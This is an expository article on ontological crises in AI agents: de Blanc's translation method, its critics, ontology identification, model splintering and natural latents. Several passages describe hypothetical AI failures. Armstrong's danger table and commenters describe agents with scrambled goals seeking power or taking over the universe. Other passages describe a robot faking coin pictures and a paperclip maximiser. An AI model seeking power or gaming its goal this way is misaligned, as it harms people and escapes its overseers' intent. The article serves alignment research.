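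De Blanc observes that φφ⁻¹ and φ⁻¹φ are both close to identity matrices, so translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers the initial information. This description fits the old squares, which return to themselves with probabilities of 1, 0.851, 0.856 and 1. But for the new squares the probabilities are 1, 0.715, 0.276, 0.715 and 1, and the middle square is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours than as itself.

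Better maps could not remove this loss. The return probabilities of the new squares have the same sum as those of the old squares, because φ⁻¹φ and φφ⁻¹ have the same trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). That sum is about 3.71 here and cannot exceed 4 with four old squares, so the five new squares cannot all return to themselves with certainty.

The printed φφ⁻¹ also contains an error. The entry in its first row and third column is 0.137, which makes the third column add up to 1.136. Multiplying the matrices gives 0.001 for that entry, and the column then adds up to 1. The error does not affect the translated goals, which depend only on φ.

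### Limits that de Blanc admits

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and hopes it will start work on the subject rather than finish it. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) likewise calls the paper "a preliminary attempt". The method covers only finite state models and is computationally intractable for large ones. A system of 100 on-off switches has 2^100 states, and φ needs a column for each new state. The method therefore cannot handle the temperature example, where the states are continuous as well as numerous. De Blanc leaves others to handle continuous models, large structured models, and models whose time steps differ in length.

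The agent's sensors and motors must also stay the same. Pärnpuu's variation on the corridor shows why. His agent can move only left and right, but it sees a whole grid of four rows. If the top row is five squares long and the agent is in the second row, it cannot reach the square furthest to the right, and Pärnpuu finds it unclear what the agent would do. If it sensed only the ends of its own row, de Blanc's method could match the end of that row to the old right end. But an agent that sees the whole grid has new sensor symbols, which the method cannot relate to the old ones.

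De Blanc was also uneasy about treating uncertainty over models separately from uncertainty over states. He suggested a single model in which the programmer assigns utilities to some of the states and the agent generalises to the rest. He thought that studying how people reinterpret their own values might also help. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the goals that depended on that faith.

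### Objections to the method

jimrandomh (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, put the paper up for discussion on LessWrong. One commenter agreed that the problem was important but thought that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature", because changing ontologies raises so many hard philosophical problems. The commenter wondered whether de Blanc meant the approach seriously or only as a teaching device.

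De Blanc's modest claims for the method answer part of this worry, but a simple case shows that it is justified. Suppose a button switches a light on and off inside a sealed box, and the agent wants the light to be on. Its sensors give the same reading either way. Its new model also has two states, and the button switches between them. "On" can be matched to either new state. Both matches are perfect isomorphisms with a total of zero, but one preserves the goal and the other reverses it. The method cannot distinguish between them, because its result must not depend on the names of the states. Yet de Blanc wanted to allow goals like this one, about things the agent cannot perceive.

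*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* (niplav, 2024) offers a partial remedy. It restates the method for Markov decision processes, which have a reward for each state and a probability distribution over starting states. niplav drops the output matrix and requires the maps to match the starting distributions as well. This settles which match is right if each model assigns probability 1 to a single starting state for the light, but the tie remains if both models assign equal probability to every starting state.

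A second commenter in the 2011 discussion asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a choice the paper does not explain. The divergence is not symmetric, so the commenter wondered whether an agent using it would behave erratically when it changed ontologies. The asymmetry looks harmless here because the total includes a simulation in each direction, and exchanging the old and new models only swaps φ and φ⁻¹.

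The choice of measure does affect the result, though. Suppose the maps have the same pattern as de Blanc's but without the stray 0.014 and 0.001, so that φ⁻¹ sends old squares 2 and 3 to new squares 2 and 4 respectively with probability p, and otherwise to the middle square. With his measure, the total error is lowest when p is about 0.71 and φ splits the middle square equally, which is very close to what he found. If each error is instead measured by how much probability would have to be moved to correct the prediction, the total is 6 − 2p however φ splits the middle square. The best p is then 1, and every split is equally good, so the goal of standing on the second square could give the middle square any utility from 0 to 1. Using the Kullback-Leibler divergence therefore determines how much the agent values the middle square, and de Blanc gives no reason why it should.

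The smaller of two quibbles in a later LessWrong reply was that an agent should not have to construct φ, because the evidence for a new ontology usually suggests how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, limited velocities to the speed of light and also explained how to combine them. If such a map is available, the agent can use it in U∘φ and skip the search. The search is for cases where no map is available, and niplav counts the method's ability to infer one from the models' behaviour alone as an advantage.

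The larger quibble was that U∘φ may be the wrong utility function even if φ is right. Suppose an agent wants to get as far as possible along a line with positions 0 to 9, and its utility is its position number. It then learns that there are 100 positions, and φ maps each block of ten to one old position. Positions 90 to 99 are now all worth 9, so the agent has no reason to go beyond 90. The reply proposed giving the agent preferences about utility functions, for instance for smooth, symmetric or simple ones. The agent would choose the function it liked best among those whose average over each block equals the old utility. One such function is the straight line x/10 − 0.45, where x is the new position number.

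Another reader answered that φ assigns probabilities and so can produce gradual changes. The corridor example supports this: the goal of getting as far right as possible gives the middle square 2.494, between its neighbours' 2 and 3. But nothing in de Blanc's total rewards smoothness, and his method may not handle the line of 100 positions anyway. If each action moves the agent by one position in both models, crossing the line takes about ten times as many steps in the new model, and de Blanc did not resolve how to handle such a mismatch of time steps.

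The quibbles also include a case that no choice of φ can settle. A robot's programmers make it cautious about gambling with one resource, and it later discovers a second resource that its old model did not contain. Whether it should be equally cautious about the second depends on what the programmers would have wanted, and its old utility function contains no information about that.

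## How later research took up the problem of changing ontologies

### Learning a goal instead of translating it

An agent that discovers something its old model lacked needs guidance beyond its old utility function. Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), published the same year as de Blanc's paper, proposed agents that look for such guidance. These "value learners" start out uncertain about their utility function and learn it from experience. The designers only have to supply a rule for what counts as evidence about the utility function.

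In the five-square corridor, a value learner might give probability 0.7 to the hypothesis that its programmers meant "one step from the left end" and 0.3 to "two steps from the right end". The second square then has an expected utility of 0.7 and the middle square 0.3. If the programmers' reactions raise the probability of the second hypothesis above 0.5, the learner moves to the middle.

Dewey's paper cites nothing by de Blanc, although de Blanc advised him. Dewey's utility functions score what the agent perceives, so they stay well defined when the agent's model of physics changes. De Blanc remembered Dewey talking about a "hidden reward tape", presumably a record of rewards that the agent cannot see, but thought it was not in the paper.

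The difficulty reappears in the evidence rule. If the rule is that programmers' approval indicates value, the agent must be able to identify the programmers in its current model. An agent that identifies them as arrangements of atoms may later adopt a model that contains only quantum fields.

### Human values after a change of world view

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai applied de Blanc's term to people. His example is a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot models the world as everyday objects such as coins and pets, which its utility function takes as input. When a prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics, the utility function no longer gets the input it needs, and the robot crashes.

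Dai thinks people have the same kind of goals. Their everyday models divide the world into the self, other people and "dumb matter", and treat pain as a property attached to a person, but physics has no such labels. People avoid the crash because they keep the old model and consult physics only where it improves a prediction, so they never have to decide which particle movements count as pain. Dai doubts that this will work in a future where someone might have a vast number of copies or merge with other minds.

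He also doubts that losing faith in God, the usual human example, is much of a crisis. A world of self, other people and matter closely resembles the same world with gods added, and both differ greatly from a world of particles. He suggests that there may be no principled translation, because evolution put human world models together haphazardly. One commenter thought the problem was instead that too many translations are acceptable if the only requirement is that the robot still collects change in its original surroundings, and that further requirements need not rule them all out.

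Another commenter separated objects that turn out not to be fundamental from objects that turn out not to exist. Coins consist of particles, so a translation can map them to something in the new model. Pärnpuu gives the harder case of a system whose goal is to find the sister of someone who has no sister. He treats this as a special case and divides the main problem into changes that make the model more or less detailed and changes that keep the same level of detail but alter the context, as when a pointing finger is harmless in one culture and insulting in another. He expects the two kinds of change to need different methods.

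### What a failed translation might do

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called de Blanc's approach sensible and considered what might happen if such an approach failed. He ranked the outcomes by danger:

| Result of the crisis | Danger | Armstrong's reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot understand the world | None | It can do nothing, though this is very unlikely |
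| The utilities are scrambled and the agent cannot influence them | Low | It will probably stop acting |
| The utilities are scrambled but the agent can influence them | Very high | It will seek power, though people may notice its bizarre goal |
| The old utilities remain, with a lot of noise | Maximal | People will struggle to notice the change |
| The old utilities remain, with a little noise | High | Some built-in precautions may still work |

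The "low" rating drew the most convincing objections. An agent with almost no influence over its utility still has a reason to gather resources, in case it finds a way to increase that influence. One commenter imagined an agent that cares only about moving a dust speck by a micrometre on a distant planet that almost certainly does not exist, and that would take over the universe in case the planet did exist. Armstrong replied that he meant utilities that are impossible to influence, but an agent is unlikely to be certain that its utility is one of these. Another commenter thought that parts of the system, such as a program that manages memory, might keep pursuing their own tasks after the main goal had stopped guiding the system.

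Another objection to the whole table was that evidence cannot make an agent abandon its ontology if its prior and utility function both use that ontology. The agent either becomes confused or explains the evidence in the old terms. De Blanc's agent differs because it explicitly replaces one model with another.

### Ontology identification and the diamond maximiser

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the problem part of its research agenda. MIRI announced the agenda in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, later retitled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) state the problem of ontology identification. They ask how, given a goal in one ontology and a model of the world, one can find the goal's ontology inside the model,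 and what kinds of model make this possible.

Soares and Fallenstein cite de Blanc for the claim that an agent needs an explicit mechanism for changes of ontology, but they do not adopt his mechanism. His method starts with two tables of states, whereas their world model may be any program that predicts the agent's observations, with unlabelled parts. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Soares on the related problem of how an agent can learn about and achieve goals in a universe that contains and computes the agent.

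The example is an agent that should make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define, which separates the problem of changing ontologies from the vagueness of goals like human flourishing. *Diamond maximizer* defines diamond as carbon atoms with covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms, and carbon as any nucleus with six protons. The agent's utility is the total time, in the sense of relativity, that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way.

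According to Pärnpuu, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Ontology identification* for the website Arbital. The article explains why AIXI cannot easily have this goal. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict its sensory input. One of these programs might contain a detailed model of every atom, but there is no general rule for finding the atoms in the program's memory.

Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. They allow only hypotheses that describe universes of classical atoms and represent each carbon atom by the number 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts every 6 with exactly four other 6s on its list. To avoid a separate problem, the example assumes that the agent knows how to calculate its webcam input from the atoms around it.

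The agent then sees the results of quantum experiments. Since it can consider only atomic universes, its simplest explanation is that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe it believes lies outside this computer. Its predictions may be excellent, and its utility function has not changed, but it has no reason to make diamonds in the universe where its programmers live.

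A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons. Yudkowsky calls this step "utility rebinding" and writes that nobody has a candidate formula for it. He is right about arbitrary programs, but the claim is too strong if it also covers finite models, because de Blanc's formula is a candidate for those.

Even this rebinding involves a judgement about value. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as carbon-12, but it has two more neutrons. The programmers never said whether it counts as carbon, because they did not know about neutrons. The definition in *Diamond maximizer* includes it by allowing any number of neutrons, but only someone who knows nuclear physics could have written that definition. Yudkowsky compares the question with how much people should care about chimpanzees, which have only some of the parts and abilities of a human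 mind.

His main proposal is to restrict the hypotheses to models whose parts people can inspect. In a causal model, for example, a program could search for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, or for objects bonded to four similar objects. The agent would repeat the search whenever its model changed. In the corridor, a search for "the square where the right-end sensor responds" would find the fifth square, while a search for "the square one step from the left end" would find the second. The programmers would therefore settle the ambiguity in advance by choosing the search.

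An agent that searches for the cause of its pictures risks concluding that the cause is a simulator, if it believes that distant civilisations simulate agents like it. If the search finds several matches, Yudkowsky would rather have the agent ask its programmers than pursue a weighted mixture of those matches. De Blanc's φ produces such a mixture for the middle square.

Commenters on *Implications of automated ontology identification* raise a problem for learning the search from examples. They ask where the information about values would come from if a finite set of factual answers were enough for a task that required an understanding of human values. One answer was that it comes from the assumption that there is a true boundary to find. Examples from the four-square corridor would not be enough to identify that boundary, since they all fit both "one step from the left end" and "two steps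 from the right end". A preference for simpler rules might select one of these, but that preference would then determine what the agent values.

### Goals that splinter

Armstrong later studied what happens when one imperfect model replaces another. In *Technical model refinement formalism*, he represents a model by a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. For a gas, the features might be pressure, volume and temperature. The ideal gas law treats all gases alike, but the more accurate van der Waals equation distinguishes between them, so "a litre of gas" becomes a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on. Armstrong calls this "model splintering".

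A goal splinters if it can be extended to the new model in several natural ways that conflict in situations likely to arise. Armstrong's *“Generalised” models* gives the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. This person had strong preferences but did not need to rank these loyalties until Yugoslavia broke up.

A goal carries over only if its natural extensions agree wherever it matters. In the corridor, the right-end goal meets this condition, but the second-square goal does not. One extension of the second-square goal gives the five squares utilities of 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the other gives them 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. An agent that cautiously uses the lower utility for each square gives every square 0, so caution alone gives it no reason to prefer one square over another.

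Armstrong regards such disagreements as good moments for an agent to act conservatively or ask for feedback. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, give a more general reason to ask. They extend a standard theory of rational choice to agents uncertain about their own values, and prove that under broad conditions pausing to refine those values has positive expected utility. If both extensions are equally likely in the corridor, going straight to either square has an expected utility of 0.5. Asking first raises this to 1, so it is worthwhile if the asking itself loses less than 0.5 in utility. This calculation assumes that the programmers know the answer. If their own idea of the goal has splintered too, they may have to make a new decision.

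One critic thought Armstrong was combining two problems, since an ontological crisis begins with a change in the model, while new surroundings can cause errors without such a change. For example, a classifier trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs may call a white cat a dog, even though its set of features has not changed. Armstrong replied that methods for dealing with one problem may still help with the other.

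### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for variables that another agent's model is guaranteed to contain. Two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable, one that is in the model but not directly observed. Alice wants to know when she can calculate her latent from Bob's, whichever one he has chosen.

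Her latent must meet two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once the latent is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent. The bias of a die does this for two sets of rolls. Bob's latent must meet this condition too.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂. If both are small patches in a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is roughly such a variable.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The proof that it carries over is short in the exact case. By redundancy, Alice's latent equals some function f₁(X₁) and also some f₂(X₂). Given any value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But these two functions are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant. Each value of Bob's latent therefore determines the value of Alice's.

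Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. Alice can therefore be sure of a translation only if she can calculate her latent from X₁ alone. By the same argument, she must also be able to calculate it from X₂ alone.

The result tolerates small errors in these conditions. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and finds the median result, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the average uncertainty about the first median is about 0.06 bits once the second batch is known, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The median is therefore nearly redundant, and the bias nearly determines it.

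Suppose two sensors read the agent's square in the corridor and each reports "left end", "right end" or "neither". The report meets both conditions. If the old and new models give the same probabilities to the reports, then, as before, the right end has a guaranteed counterpart in the new model. The exact square does not, because neither sensor can distinguish old square 2 from old square 3.

Longer observations can distinguish the squares, but then the models disagree. Suppose the agent walks from the left end to the right, and at each square let X₁ be the number of steps taken and X₂ the number still to go. In the old model they add up to 3. Either one determines the square, so the square is a natural latent. In the new model they add up to 4. No pair of numbers possible in one model is possible in the other, so the theorem does not apply.

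This seriously limits the theorem's use in ontological crises, because an agent often changes its model when the old one predicts badly. Under the theorem, the models can disagree about other observables, but the goal has to depend on things that both predict equally well.

De Blanc's temperature goal has better prospects. Wentworth and Lorell use the temperature of a gas at thermal equilibrium as a standard example of a natural latent, since distant parts of the gas share a temperature and are otherwise independent. If an agent moves from classical to quantum physics, X₁ and X₂ could be readings from distant thermometers, which both theories predict. But if the agent warms one thermometer, its reading no longer indicates the temperature of the gas. The guarantee covers situations on which the models agree, and an agent pursuing a goal may create situations it doesn't cover.

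### Evidence from trained models

Whether trained systems share enough concepts for such translations is partly an empirical question. Wentworth and Lorell note that researchers have successfully combined parts of different neural networks, and that a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues suggests that modern networks largely converge on common representations. This is encouraging, but these networks learn from photographs, text and code that people made. Their agreement may come from the shared data, so it is weak evidence about a system whose model of physics goes beyond what people know.

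*Vector Ontologies as an LLM world view extraction method* (2025) tested an ontology that people had chosen. The experimenters placed musical genres in a predefined space using a language model's responses to differently worded requests, such as "Queue up some" followed by the genre. The positions were consistent overall but shifted with the wording. The experimenters found a correlation between wording and position and took it as evidence that the space reflects the model's internal representations. If a goal were defined over this space, the same genre could receive different utilities depending on how someone asked for it. The test also did not replace the model's ontology, so it does not show whether a goal would survive such a change.

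### Whether science requires changing goals

Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, makes the more radical argument that many combinations of mind and goal are unstable, while accepting that the space of possible minds is very large. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals are independent, so a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal, including making paperclips.

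His argument starts with how well people survive changes of world view, which he attributes to their lack of a single fixed utility function. A person is slightly different in the morning and the evening, and also simulates other people's perspectives. These versions respond to a discovery in different ways, some cope better than others, and their values then merge. If this is the only way to survive an ontological crisis, any mind that can do science must be open to changes in its values. A paperclip maximiser with a rigid goal could not make the discoveries it needed to take over the world, while one flexible enough to make them would gradually stop valuing paperclips. Gillis does not find this very reassuring, because the new goal might be just as dangerous.

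The word "only" is the weak step, because a commenter on Dai's post had already described another way. An agent can keep both the process that turns the world into its old map and the process that assigns values to that map. Together they assign a value to any world that the new physics describes. Dai's robot could predict with particle physics, calculate what its old vision system would output in each predicted future, and count the coins in that output. Its goal would stay fixed however often its physics changed. The robot might fill the house with convincing pictures of coins, but that would be a fault in its goal, not in its ability to do science.

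AIXI is also a counterexample, at least in theory, because it can move from classical to quantum predictions without redefining its rewards. Pärnpuu argues that even systems whose goals are meant to evolve need a way to carry goals between models, because otherwise nothing connects their current goals to their actions.

Gillis's argument is stronger against the expectation that a trained system will keep its goal by default than against the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that an intelligent agent with a given goal is possible. The thesis doesn't imply that the agent will still have that goal after learning new physics, and Gillis's account of human minds describes one way the agent could lose it.
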